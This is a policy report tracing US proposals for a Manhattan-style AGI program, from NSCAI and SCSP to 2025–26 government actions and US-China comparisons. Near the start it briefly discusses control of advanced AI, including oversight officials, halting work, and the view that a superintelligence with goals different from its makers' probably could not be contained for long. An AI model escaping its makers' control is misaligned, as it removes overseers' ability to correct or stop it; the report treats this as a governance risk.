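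The Harrises expected the project to cost significantly more than the $300 billion a year that cloud companies were already spending, which was almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They proposed that private investors pay for more capable AI in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund, with money that does not expire at the end of the year. This plan is much more detailed than the Commission's request for multiyear contracts, which did not separate work that companies would do anyway from work that only the government would pay for.

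The project would also need people with the authority to stop it. The Harrises want several leaders, each responsible for a different concern, to approve any training run likely to produce a dangerous system. They want a full-time official to monitor whether the developers can still control their AI. They also want it to be possible to halt work after a serious breach. They are optimistic that control is possible, but they wrote that a superintelligence with goals different from its makers' probably could not be contained for long.

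Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt, are more pessimistic. They judge that a US national project would carry a high risk of loss of control, war and a lasting authoritarian regime, but a low risk of misuse. They judge that lightly regulated private development would carry a high risk of loss of control and misuse, and a medium risk of war and a lasting authoritarian regime. If these judgments are right, putting AGI under government control would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but make war more likely, and the risk of losing control would stay about the same.

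### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, described AI as a race but left private companies to run it, with help from faster data center permits, lighter regulation and export support. The administration also promised to lead the creation of the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*). The part of the plan closest to the DX request was a recommendation that the Pentagon arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency, whereas a DX rating would also have applied in ordinary times.

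President Trump used the Commission's comparison himself in November 2025. His order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and described the country as in a race for global technology dominance. But the mission is meant to use AI in science, not to build AGI. Its core is an Energy Department platform that combines supercomputers, federal datasets and AI models for work on subjects such as fusion, critical materials and biotechnology. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

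*Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials compared the mission's scale with both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Those two programs had opposite rules on secrecy, so the comparisons can only have been about size and urgency. The Federal Register text includes safeguards that the Commission left out, such as vetting for outside users and cybersecurity standards for partners. It provides no money, since only Congress can appropriate funds, and much of the work is "subject to available appropriations".

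Congress addressed AGI by name in the defense act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 2026. A Senate bill, summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense*, had the same deadline and the same two chairs but called the group the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Under the act, the committee must forecast the path to AGI, write a policy for adopting and governing it, and assess rivals' pursuit of it. That assessment could supply the estimate of China's progress that the Commission's case lacked.

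The committee's task is to prepare the military for AGI that others build, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues doubt the committee will have much effect unless legislators keep pressing, because Congress gave it no staff or budget and required only one meeting every three months. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that the committee existed.

The same act contains some of the protection against theft that an AGI program would need. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. The Pentagon must also develop security standards for its AI contractors, while considering how much the standards would slow them down. Written guidance is far less than the new, specially built data centers that Harris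 and Harris thought necessary.

In 2026 the administration focused on using commercial AI quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January memo that "speed wins" and that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its makers intend. Basumallik and colleagues also describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. This policy depends on competition among companies, unlike the Manhattan Project, which put the work under one organization.

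On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but relies on the companies to police themselves. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

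The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If the new term covers everything agencies used to call AI, it includes many systems the government already owns, so a law requiring the government to acquire super intelligence would mean very little.

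Congress had not finished the defense act for 2027 by early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues found in the earlier drafts cover autonomous weapons, AI agents, AI incident reporting and competition among suppliers. They do not mention a program to build AGI.

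None of these measures meets any part of the Commission's 2024 request. The government has no program to acquire AGI. Congress has not created the broad multiyear contracting authority or the funding for AI and data center companies that the Commission wanted, and none of the measures gives AI supplies a DX rating. The Genesis Mission shares the Commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project, its language of a race and its idea of partnership with companies, but has a different goal.

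Neither the Genesis order nor the published accounts of the defense act and the September accord mention the Commission. Harris and Harris cite the AGI recommendation, as does Hastings-Woodhouse, but they are private researchers. Presidents and legislators seldom name the people who gave them an idea, so the lack of credit is weak evidence that the Commission had no influence. The stronger evidence is that, two years after the recommendation, private companies were still building the most advanced AI with investors' money.

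## From the national AI commission to the Special Competitive Studies Project

More than three years before the Commission proposed an AGI program, another federal commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), submitted its 756-page final report to Congress. It did so on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The commissioners wrote that "we must win the AI competition" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021), but they were not talking about AGI. Several of NSCAI's leaders and staff then moved to SCSP, which by 2024 was describing the contest as a race to AGI.

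### What NSCAI meant by winning

NSCAI wanted the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. That meant having the trained staff, data and computing power to use AI routinely. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* lists other proposals, including a Technology Competitiveness Council, a law to expand science and AI education, and a US-China dialogue in which American diplomats would press China to follow international rules on new technology. The commissioners also wanted American chip manufacturing to stay two generations ahead of China's.

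The commission called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and expected the federal government to eventually spend hundreds of billions, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. It modeled this public investment on the interstate highway system. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, but the Pentagon's AI budget request grew only from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race framing.

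The commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change, a passage quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. But they thought the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or all technology trade with China, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

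The executive summary of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) begins by rejecting the usual historical comparisons. AI "is not a single technology breakthrough", the commissioners wrote, and the race for supremacy in it "is not like the space race to the moon". If they were right, no country can win the race once and for all. The United States might lead China in translating intercepted calls and trail it in controlling drones, and a year later both positions could be reversed. Winning would mean staying ahead in most of the uses that matter for as long as the rivalry lasts.

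### The move to SCSP and to AGI

When NSCAI closed, its leaders wanted to keep the team together. According to AI Today (2025), a magazine produced for SCSP's annual trade show, Henry Kissinger suggested that Schmidt revive the model of the Rockefeller Special Studies Project to address AI and the threat from China. Kissinger had directed that project, a private panel that wrote reports on American Cold War policy, in the 1950s, before he became secretary of state. SCSP hired at least a dozen former NSCAI staff, according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. One was Ylli Bajraktari, NSCAI's executive director, who became SCSP's president.

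SCSP kept NSCAI's working method. NSCAI had paired the chapters of its report with "Blueprints for Action", which set out steps for the government to take. SCSP's panels likewise write action plans and memos that an official could adopt with little rewriting. SCSP also widened the scope to include energy, biotechnology, manufacturing and foreign policy. It treats the years to 2030 as "the critical window for shaping the future".

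SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness*, published in May 2024, presented AGI as a national goal. The report was modeled on NSC-68, the 1950 government paper that argued for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. SCSP gave the country three options: carry on as before, withdraw from the world, or mobilize its technology, economy and armed forces together. It favored mobilization and wanted a collective national effort to win a race to AGI. It cited the Manhattan Project, the space race, the internet and the COVID-19 vaccines as precedents. Its practical proposals were modest by comparison. The government would find out what was holding up American progress toward AGI, prepare schools and workers for disruption, fund work on safety and coordinate with allies.

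SCSP therefore connected AGI, a race with China and the Manhattan Project six months before the Commission did. Kuiken, who says he proposed the AGI program to his fellow commissioners, advises SCSP and may have taken the idea from there. But the idea was also circulating widely by then. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. Kuiken could also have taken the idea from that essay or thought of it himself.

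### How the January 2025 memo describes the problem

SCSP wrote a series of memos for the incoming Trump administration. The first question for the new president in the cover letter, *Seizing the Tech Future*, is whether the country is ready for AGI. The six-page memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* has the stated objective of ensuring "U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency".

SCSP described the United States and China as "openly competing for global leadership in AGI" and compared their current technology, national ambition, and infrastructure. In technology, the United States led in large AI models and had almost nine times as much private AI investment as China in 2023, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly just beaten one of OpenAI's main models. On ambition, SCSP thought China was better organized, because two Beijing research institutes openly aimed at AGI while the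 United States had no named AGI program. It called the picture on infrastructure mixed, because the United States had better chips and data centers while China had more electricity and more 5G base stations.

Electricity matters a great deal to AI developers, but base stations carry AI's answers to phones and have almost nothing to do with building AGI. SCSP included base stations in its comparison because it was comparing both the ability to create AGI and the ability to spread it through an economy. It called AGI the "next general purpose technology", after electricity and digital computing. A crash program helps to invent such a technology much more than it helps to spread it, so this description is a weak argument for the Manhattan-style programs that SCSP went on to recommend.

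### The memo's definition of AGI and its sources

SCSP did not define AGI. It cited a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that sorts general-purpose AI into levels by comparing its performance with people's. "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most intellectual tasks. "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th, and "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI.

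SCSP noted that virtuoso AGI did not exist yet but did not choose a level for the government to aim at. The paper's scale already counts ChatGPT as a form of AGI, while the Commission's phrase about surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task" corresponds to the superhuman level. Officials could have thought the two bodies had recommended the same thing while having goals in mind that were four levels apart.

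SCSP also wrote that "the next level of AGI" was expected in 2025, citing two sources. One was a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which stood to gain from a national program. Altman made the looser prediction that AI agents might begin to join the workforce that year. The other source was a magazine article by Bajraktari, SCSP's own president.

Most of the memo's 26 notes cite outside sources, such as Stanford University's AI Index and the International Energy Agency. Four cite work by SCSP, Bajraktari or NSCAI. A few cite sources that don't match the sentences they are attached to. For instance, SCSP cited a translation of a 2017 government plan for "President Xi's statements" on leading the world in AI by 2030. The link for one data center figure, which came from a market research firm, has a tag showing that someone reached the page through ChatGPT, though that is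 not evidence against the figure.

### The programs and the money

SCSP recommended running several "moonshot" programs at once, "dedicated to acquiring AGI platforms and applications for national security purposes". It reasoned that more than one attempt was "affordable" because AGI, unlike the space race, "is not a pure hardware game", but it gave no cost estimate. Making several attempts is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which method will work, which is why Operation Warp Speed backed several vaccines. But the leading developers' main method is to use more computing power, which requires very expensive hardware. If that method is right, three programs that split a fixed supply of chips equally will each have a third of what a single program would have.

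The memo proposes one specific project, a "Washington D.C. AGI System". The government would build a large computing cluster on a military base in the region, where permits come quickly and military engineers are available. A general would run it, under the president's AI czar. SCSP compared this arrangement with Warp Speed, which left the companies in charge of their own vaccines. A cluster on a base under a general is much closer to Los Alamos.

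Two small groups would direct the wider effort. A steering committee would work for six months and report to the president. Its model was the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which brought scientists into war work on radar and the atomic bomb. A permanent team of strategists under the vice president would follow related technologies such as energy and networking. SCSP added the Apollo program to its models in the notes to *AGI with PJ Maykish*, a podcast episode with one of its senior advisors, though NSCAI had said four years earlier that AI was not like the race to the Moon.

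SCSP proposed one or more funds to "completely support" the Manhattan-like programs and all government AI outside the Defense Department. A national infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans and loan guarantees for AGI infrastructure and buy shares in projects, so that private investors carried part of the cost. SCSP called this plan "conservative". It named no amounts, but paying for several crash programs and all civilian federal AI would be a very large commitment.

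### Attack and defense

SCSP wanted the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems "weaponized against the United States". Citing NSCAI's report, it gave platforms for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and autonomous propaganda as examples of such threats.

A government should plan for attacks of this kind. But the word "weaponized" is hard to apply, because one data center can run a cyberattack and a hospital's scheduling software on the same chips. SCSP did not say who would decide that a system had become a weapon, or on what evidence. China could adopt the same policy, and a cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general to gain national advantage, would be among its clearest targets.

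The defensive list has nine items. SCSP asked for strict export controls on AGI source code, hardware designs and training data, mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers, and better protection against research theft from companies and universities. It wanted the agencies that try to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons to cover AGI too. It also favored international cooperation on AGI security, including shared research and common standards.

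The last three items are closer to questions. SCSP wrote that the country needed "a simple position" on open-source models, clear rules for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and, under the heading "The Nationalization Issue", a clearer division of roles between government and companies. SCSP left for later the question of whether the government should own AGI, which is the main decision in a program to acquire it.

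### The memo and the Commission's proposal compared

| | The Commission, November 2024 | SCSP, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability | "acquiring AGI platforms and applications" for national security |
| Number of programs | One | Several in parallel |
| Definition of AGI | Two-part, with two different standards | None; cites a scale of levels |
| Leadership | None named | AI czar and a general for the Washington cluster; a steering committee under the president |
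| Money | Multiyear contracts and "associated funding" | Federal funds and an infrastructure bank |
| Amount | None | None |
| Priority for supplies | DX rating | None |
| Timetable | None | Six months for the steering committee; otherwise "ambitious timelines" |
| Protection against theft | None | Export controls, cybersecurity standards, research security |
| Attacks on rival systems | None | Options for the president |

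The Commission was more specific than SCSP about purchasing but less specific about who would be in charge. SCSP also addressed a serious gap in the Commission's proposal by asking for protection against theft. In 2025, Harris and Harris went further, arguing that security had to come before any rush. Neither the Commission nor SCSP offered a test for when the program had succeeded.

SCSP's memo did not mention the Commission, although the Commission had made its proposal two months earlier and the press had covered it. The memo therefore does not endorse the Commission's text. The similarities more plausibly come from people the two groups had in common and a debate they both took part in.

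### How the bodies cite one another

On 6 February 2025, weeks after the memo, an SCSP director testified at a Commission hearing on China's industrial policy. In his *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Lin (2025) said he was drawing on SCSP's work. His main exhibit was SCSP's scorecard of which country leads in 12 technologies, and eight of his 30 notes cite SCSP publications.

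His passage on the two Chinese institutes that aim at AGI repeats the memo's word for word and cites the same two web pages, both from the institutes' own websites. Both passages come from one organization's reading of those pages, but a congressional aide who read the memo in January and the testimony in February might think that two experts had separately found two Chinese AGI programs. The institutes exist and say they want AGI, but repeating the passage adds no evidence about the Chinese government's plans beyond what is on their websites.

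Lin also mistakenly quoted a goal from China's 2017 AI plan as a target for 2025. A second reader might have caught this, because a page later he quoted almost the same words as the target for 2030.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has similarly cited itself. In March 2026 its staff published *Two Loops*, a paper on Chinese open-weight models. Its section on key AI concepts explains AGI by quoting the ambiguous definition from the Commission's 2024 report. That definition now serves as reference material for people learning about AI.

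NSCAI's proposals have lasted in the same way. In 2021 it recommended a Technology Competitiveness Council, which was the first of five steps that Lin proposed to the Commission four years later. The people repeating these proposals worked for NSCAI or its successor, so the repetition shows persistence more than growing agreement, though it is legitimate for advisers to repeat good advice until someone takes it.

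A citation adds independent support when the citing body has looked at different evidence, or has checked the first body's evidence and could have rejected it. A Commission hearing can do some of this, because commissioners question witnesses and hear from several organizations. Lin added new information when he pointed out that DeepSeek had no direct government connection, which he called an interesting contrast to the usual picture of Chinese innovation as government-run. This weakens the memo's claim that China is better organized to pursue AGI. He also concluded that China succeeds by spreading technologies through its industry, often after Americans have invented them, and that leadership depends on "who builds" the future as well as who invents it. He did not ask the Commission for an AGI program, and his account of how China catches up is a reason to doubt that inventing AGI first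 would do much to decide which country leads.

### SCSP's work in 2025 and 2026

The reports that SCSP featured on its website in October 2026 cover electric vehicles, fusion, commercial space, espionage and Army careers, and none has AGI in its title. The closest is *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*, from that month. Diffusion means the spread of a technology to its users. *The Open Frontier* names the same opponent as the memo and also uses the word "race", but the goal is different, because a country can lead in diffusion with models well short of AGI. SCSP has not withdrawn the memo, and its website still lists the series.

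The Trump administration had made a similar shift. According to Transformer, several of its officials rejected the idea that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology.

SCSP has also set up its own commissions, including the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, which released preliminary findings in October 2026, and the Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy. The robotics commission's name closely resembles that of NSCAI, the federal commission from which SCSP grew. Congress created neither of the SCSP commissions, though a reader who knows NSCAI's history could easily assume it did.

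SCSP ran its largest recent project on AI and jobs with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In October 2025 SCSP announced the Task Force on AI and the Future of Work "at the direction of" Schmidt and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Bajraktari and Nvidia co-founder Chris Malachowsky chaired it with two senators, Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report*, published in May 2026, stated the mission as the United States leading the world in AI with American workers at the center.

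The final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out in December 2026, two months later than planned. None of its ten main findings mentions AGI or China. The task force found that AI has not caused mass unemployment and that early signs in the labor market are mixed. It made 19 recommendations. Some would increase AI use, and so demand for Nvidia's chips. They include subsidized AI accounts for students and small businesses, larger shared computing centers and AI lessons in every school. Others have no obvious benefit for Nvidia. The Labor Department would collect better data on jobs lost to AI, and the government would decide in advance which thresholds trigger help for workers.

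### Who pays, and whether it matters

SCSP is a program of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the couple's non-profit, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Companies also support SCSP through partnerships like Nvidia's and by sponsoring its annual AI+ Expo in Washington. The 2025 Expo had 36 sponsors and more than 15,000 visitors, SCSP said when it announced Google as a partner for 2026. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* that winning the race with China was "front and center" at that Expo and at an industry gala the same week. She also quoted a report in which the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, accused AI companies of using government subsidies and contracts to reduce the risk of their investments.

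The concern about conflicts of interest goes back to NSCAI. Its members included the chief executives of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. All three companies sell computing services to the government, and NSCAI recommended that the government buy more AI. Schmidt invested in several AI start-ups while chairing the commission. In an investigation republished by Newsio, Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, called this technically legal but "absolutely a conflict of interest". When the House China committee asked Schmidt about his interests before he testified, he disclosed "numerous investments" and positions at companies including Rebellion Defense, a military software firm (Schmidt, 2023).

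The same investigation found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule, and it noted that NSCAI was by design a group of industry participants. This is the usual reply, and it is persuasive in AI because few people outside the large companies have trained a leading model or bought chips by the hundred thousand. A panel without that experience could easily recommend something impossible.

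But people can know how to build AI without knowing how much public money AI companies should get. The executives on NSCAI gave expert advice and also voted on its recommendations. Congress could instead hear from executives at length and leave the votes on spending to people with no stake in it. The Food and Drug Administration does something similar when it screens the scientists on its advisory committees for financial interests in the drugs they review.

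Schmidt's Chinese investments are harder to interpret. The Tech Transparency Project found that in 2019, while he was leading NSCAI, his non-profit put nearly $17 million into a fund linked to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings. The group presented this as hypocrisy, and it is at least awkward. But it does not explain his warnings about China, because an investor in Chinese AI companies loses money if Washington acts on such warnings and restricts those companies.

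The partnership with Nvidia creates a similar tension. SCSP called for strict export controls in its memo, while Nvidia has called export controls "misguided". Nothing published shows that Nvidia's support has changed SCSP's position on chips, but SCSP now advises the government on chip exports while working with the company that would gain most from looser rules.

Critics of the race framing have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is concerned with catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic. Dismissing arguments because of who funded them would rule out most of the literature on both sides.

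A funder's interests are also a poor guide to what SCSP publishes. In March 2025, Schmidt, its chair and chief funder, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, mainly on the grounds that China would probably retaliate. SCSP's memo had recommended that model to the president two months earlier.

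## What counts as being ahead of China

In April 2026 the House China committee wrote that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western supplies. In November the same committee warned that American companies were adopting Chinese AI models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and "competitive with leading American systems". Both can be true because the first statement was mainly about chips and the second about models that any company can download and run.

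### Four kinds of lead

The Commission, SCSP and the House China committee have used words such as "winning" and "leadership" for four different achievements: reaching AGI first, having the best models, controlling the chips and computing power AI needs, and achieving the widest use of AI.

Only one country can reach AGI first, and measuring how close a country is requires agreement on what AGI means. Finding out who has the best models is easier, since anyone can give two models the same test, but the next release may reverse the result. Control of chips and compute depends on how many advanced chips a country can make or buy and whether it can stop a rival from getting them. Wide use of AI can mean use by a country's own factories and offices or by customers abroad.

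A country can lead on one of these and trail badly on another. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, but neither has a leading AI developer. Chinese companies trail in chips, yet their open-weight models are among the most downloaded in the world, according to Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to constraints on the Chinese industry and to Beijing's policy focus, which have led developers there to pursue other kinds of progress.

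Suppose an American company has a model that can design new drugs, and a Chinese company gives away an older model that can process hospital bills. Drug companies would pay for the American model, but most hospitals would take the free one. The United States would have the best model, even though China had the most users. Whether that counted as an American win would depend on what Americans wanted from AI.

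| Kind of lead | How to check it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | A test that everyone accepts, which neither the Commission nor SCSP offered | No agreed way to tell |
| Having the best models | Scores on the same tests | United States ahead by months |
| Controlling chips and compute | Output of advanced chips, and the power to cut off a rival | United States and its allies far ahead |
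| Getting AI used most widely | Downloads, customers, share of firms using AI | Depends on the measure |

### The Commission's evidence in 2024

In the report that called for an AGI program, the USCC described the United States and China as "neck-and-neck". The phrase covers every emerging technology in the chapter, including batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing, and the USCC added that either country might be ahead in a given technology. It named advanced chips, computing power, models and data as the main building blocks of AI and found the United States ahead in most of them. A legislator who took "neck-and-neck" as a description of AI would have thought the contest closer than the USCC did.

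The evidence is now mainly of historical interest:

| Measure | United States | China | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making leading-edge logic chips in volume | Ahead, through its own firms and Taiwan's TSMC | About five years behind the global leaders | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, August 2024 |
| Generative AI models | Ahead | At least one year behind | New York Times interviews with more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers, February 2024 |
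| AI development in general | Ahead | At least two years behind | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba, April 2024 |
| Elite AI researchers, by where they work | 57 percent | 12 percent | MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent |
| World cloud market, three largest firms from each country | 67 percent | 8 percent | Market-share estimates for each firm |
| Share of the world's large language models | 50 percent | 40 percent | CLSA, a brokerage, September 2023 |

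The five-year lag was in mass-producing the most advanced chips; designing them was a smaller problem. Huawei claimed that its Ascend 910B reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, by then a four-year-old design, when training large language models. Some experts thought that a large share of Huawei's chips came off the production line faulty, which made the working ones expensive. Lack of money does not explain the lag, since by one estimate in the chapter the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014.

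The two estimates for models are impressions from people in the industry, and they differ by a year. The Commission also cited analysts who thought the best Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures by June 2024. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on that view the lag was at most 15 months, closer to the engineers' estimate than to Tsai's. The commissioners acknowledged that such comparisons are difficult, quoting a remark that assessing AI models "is an art, not a science".

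The figures count researchers by where they work, so a scientist who grew up and trained in Beijing but works in California adds to the American total. This makes the American lead real but easy to lose, because a change in visa rules or a better job offer could move the same scientist into China's total.

The cloud figures show which companies rent out the most computing power. The commissioners themselves explained that this is different from controlling it, because Chinese companies could rent restricted American chips over the internet without importing any. iFlytek, a voice recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting Nvidia A100s, so some of the computing power behind the American lead was going to Chinese developers. China's three largest cloud providers held 72 percent of their own protected market and ran about 80 clusters of data centers abroad, many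 in Southeast Asia and Latin America.

China was ahead by some measures. One forecast was that it would produce 48.6 zettabytes of data in 2025, compared with 30.6 for the United States. It also had about 50 companies developing AI models, though having more developers does not mean having better AI. Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, complained that the country had "too many" large language models and was wasting computing power on them.

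These figures covered the best models, the control of chips and compute, and the spread of cloud services, which AI companies use. None of them measured progress toward AGI, so Congress could not tell from the chapter which country was closer to it.

### How SCSP keeps score

In the same month as its AGI memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) scored the United States and China in 12 technologies. *Welcome to the Arena* (2025) updated a similar exercise from 2022. For each technology, SCSP judged which country led and which the trend favored, and attached a level of confidence to each. It called these levels "confidence intervals", a statistical term for ranges of numbers, but they are only words such as "high" and "moderate".

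SCSP rated China the leader in advanced batteries, advanced manufacturing, commercial drones and 5G networks, all with high confidence. It thought the trend favored China in all of these except batteries, where the trend was contested. It rated AI "contested" on both the current position and the trend, with moderate confidence.

SCSP's analysts based the ratings on a mix of numbers and judgment that varied by technology, rather than on a formula. They gave most weight to what each country had put into use and treated measures such as research publications as indirect signs. This approach is reasonable, since no single number could compare drones with medicines. But two careful analysts could rate the same evidence differently, and a reader cannot tell how much better China would have to do for "contested" to become a Chinese lead.

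The AI rating also conflicts with the report's summary, where SCSP wrote that the United States "maintains leadership" in AI, probably because the rating combines several kinds of lead in one score. The American evidence was about money and the best models. The United States led in private investment, which SCSP also cited in its AGI memo, and had most of the world's foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Much of the Chinese evidence was about how widely AI had spread. China had the most developers of large language models, Alibaba's Qwen models were among the most downloaded, and Chinese factories were using AI in industrial robots. With separate scores, SCSP could have rated the United States ahead on models and only the spread of AI as contested.

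Even the spread of AI is hard to measure, because China looks far ahead on some indicators and much less so on others. In 2023 Chinese firms installed as many industrial robots as the rest of the world combined. But a state-affiliated Chinese source found in 2022 that only 37 percent of the country's manufacturers had reached a basic level of digitalization, and 4 percent an advanced level.

Some of SCSP's 5G figures are inconsistent. It credited China with more than 4 million base stations, or 206 per 100,000 people, but with a population of 1.4 billion the rate would be about 280. It credited the United States with about 100,000 stations, or 77 per 100,000 people, but the rate would be about 30. China leads on either set of figures, so the inconsistency doesn't change the rating, but officials should not quote the rates.

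SCSP also presented the scorecard as a sample of what NSCAI's proposed technology council might produce. The sample is useful because it gives each judgment along with the trend and the analysts' confidence. The Commission's 2024 chapter did not do this consistently.

Analysts at Rhodium Group, a research firm, have since compared the countries layer by layer without reducing AI to one rating. The firm's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that officials have fixated on chips, cloud services and models. Parts of the industry that look valuable today may become cheap commodities, and China is building positions lower down the supply chain. If so, a scorecard can accurately measure a lead in the wrong part of the industry. The choice of measure can also change which country appears to lead. China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1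 percent, according to the Green European Journal, so a scorecard based on patents would have put China far ahead in a year when American companies had the best models.

### From AGI to quantum, data and the AI stack

The Commission's later reports dealt less with AGI and more with the materials and machines behind AI. Its 2025 report contains 28 recommendations, including the "Quantum First" goal. The commissioners wrote, as quoted by Breaking Defense, that the leader in quantum computing and AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy". That claim fits quantum computing much better than AI, because a quantum computer might break today's codes.

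The 2025 proposals on AI were mostly about controlling compute. They covered chip tracking and cloud rental, but the commissioners also wanted a single agency for economic pressure. It would combine the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the Treasury's sanctions office and other bodies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. The commissioners cited China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of American controls. Merging agencies can close gaps between them, but it does not add inspectors, and it could slow enforcement for a year or two while staff moved.

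In 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission added data to its account of the race. It held a hearing in April, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), and published a staff paper in August before giving the subject a chapter in its annual report. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) begins with Beijing's 2020 decision to treat data as a factor of production, alongside land, labor and capital. Since then, officials have encouraged companies to collect, price and trade data, and companies in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing have begun listing their datasets on local exchanges.

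The staff argued that American developers have already used most of the open internet to train their models. China is now gathering company records and measurements from the physical world that nobody can copy from a website, as 观察者网 reported. This data could matter a great deal for robots, because a robot arm that fits car doors needs records of movement, force and failure rather than just text, and China has more factories in which to collect them. The staff thought this might give China an advantage in robot software for commercial and military use. Kuiken wanted a national data strategy and a congressional study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset.

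However, large amounts of data are not always useful. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described how companies that borrow on behalf of Chinese local governments were recording data as an asset and offering it as collateral, although its value was hard to establish. Some of China's new data wealth may therefore exist mainly on balance sheets. A better measure would be whether robots trained on the data outperform American ones.

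The 2026 report's other AI chapter covers the "stack", the layers of AI technology from chips upward. Its title ends in "Part One", so more on the subject will probably follow.

The Commission judged in 2026 that China's shortage of computing power was "quite large" and caused mainly by American export controls, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. China was still weak in advanced chip manufacturing, memory and chipmaking equipment, and had not found a replacement for CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use. Purchasing records from 2019 to 2025 showed units linked to the Chinese military repeatedly seeking advanced Nvidia chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, had recently bought Nvidia H200s and rented more computing power.

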